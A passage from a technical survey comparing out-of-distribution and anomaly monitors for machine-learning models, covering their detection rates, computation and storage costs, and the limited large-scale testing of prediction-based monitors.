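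No list worked best everywhere. On unfamiliar plants, the average FPR@95 was 1.2% with the WordNet list, 40.4% with the list from GPT-5.4, and 5.2% with the lists combined. A list of close relatives of the known classes is good for detecting the wrong breed of dog, but it leaves out most other things. Engineers still have to guess what the anomalies will be when they choose a list, although a language model makes it easier to cover many possibilities.

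### Running cost

The least resource-intensive monitors reuse numbers the model has already computed. The table gives estimates of the computation and storage that several methods need for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. This model performs about 4 billion multiplications per image and has 2,048 features and a thousand classes. The figure for Catalyst's computation comes from Hassan and colleagues. The other figures are calculations that assume four bytes per stored number.

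| Monitor | Extra computation per image | Extra data stored |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability or energy | Under 0.001% | Only a threshold |
| Boxes, one per class | Under 0.001% | 16 MB |
| Catalyst, using standard deviations | Under 0.01% | A cap and a threshold |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | About 0.15% | 25 MB |
| Nearest neighbour, comparing with every training image | About 65% | 10 GB |
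| Ensemble of five networks | 400% | 400 MB |

The number of multiplications is only a rough guide to speed. Reading 10 GB of stored features for each image could take longer than the arithmetic, while approximate search can avoid most of the comparisons. But the differences in the table are so large that the ranking is unlikely to change much.

Hassan and colleagues left Mahalanobis distance out of their comparison, citing its heavy computation and limited performance. Neither reason is convincing for a version that uses one layer. By calculation, that version needs a small fraction of the computation the network itself needs, and Mahalanobis scores gave the best FPR@95 for six of the eight classifiers in the Fi-ImageNet-1k study. Versions that combine several layers need more computation.

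RangeAD, which counts neurons outside their normal range, also needs little memory. Hinkamp and colleagues got good results on an ImageNet transformer by monitoring 17,664 of its neurons, and storing two limits for each takes about 140 kilobytes. By contrast, memory limits meant they could train the competing autoencoder on only a tenth of the available images.

With methods based on diffusion models, more computation doesn't necessarily improve detection. In Barkley and colleagues' comparison, one method needed 10,000 passes through its network per image and had an average AUROC of 0.854 over six pairs of datasets. SCOPED scored 0.852 with two passes and two derivative calculations. Mahalanobis distance on features from the small DINOv3 model scored 0.977 with a single pass.

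That single pass avoids extra computation only if the monitored system already uses DINOv3. Otherwise, the monitor has to run a second network on every image. The large DINOv3 model has about 300 million parameters, roughly 12 times as many as ResNet-50, so the monitor could need far more computation than the classifier it checks.

Barkley and colleagues tested ReSCOPED, a check that runs after a language model has read a request but before it starts to answer. It added 5.4 milliseconds on one graphics card with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A model that generates 50 tokens a second takes 20 milliseconds per token, so the delay would be hard to notice. ReSCOPED can also score a request while the model is still reading it, but the scores are unstable for the first few words. Activation probes take similarly little compute, which is one reason Google DeepMind and Anthropic can use them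 in production.

Distance scores, boxes and ReAct need statistics from the training data, which a company may not have if it bought the model or if privacy rules restrict the data. Kim and colleagues compared methods by what they require. Across ten classifiers, the best method that used training data had an average FPR@95 of 58%, and the best that used gradients (which take extra computation) had 60%. Their own method, which needs neither, did better, at 53%. They left out distance scores, which they acknowledge still perform better, so access to the training data remains valuable.

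### Expectation models remain mostly untested at scale

Monitors that compare predictions with a learned expectation have been tested much less than feature-based scores. Most evidence on these monitors comes from prototypes, small sets of events or artificial errors.

| Monitor or proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| World model that predicts sensor readings, by Jha and colleagues | A design, with no published results on how many errors it catches |
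| Two-layer monitor by Roy and colleagues | Standard sets of small images, and still photographs with inserted objects |
| Measures of surprising traffic, from Waymo | Two recorded events |
| DINO-Explorer | 178 minutes of underwater video, processed on a workstation |
| ReAP, for robots | Ten simulated tasks, three more held out of training, and three tasks on one real robot |
| CENTRY | Theorems and an illustrative example |

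ReAP comes closest to a test of a monitor in use, because it had to predict real failures by the robot's own policy.

Roy and colleagues used more than 100,000 photographs, but the out-of-context objects in them were added artificially, so more photographs of this kind would not be enough to show how well these monitors work. A convincing test would run the monitor on long recordings from ordinary use and compare its alarms with the monitored model's mistakes. People would also have to label a sample of the accepted predictions to estimate how many errors the monitor missed. Such recordings are expensive to label because serious mistakes are rare. If a perception model makes one dangerous error in 100,000 frames, a test with 100 such errors needs about 10 million frames, or 93 hours of video at 30 frames a second.
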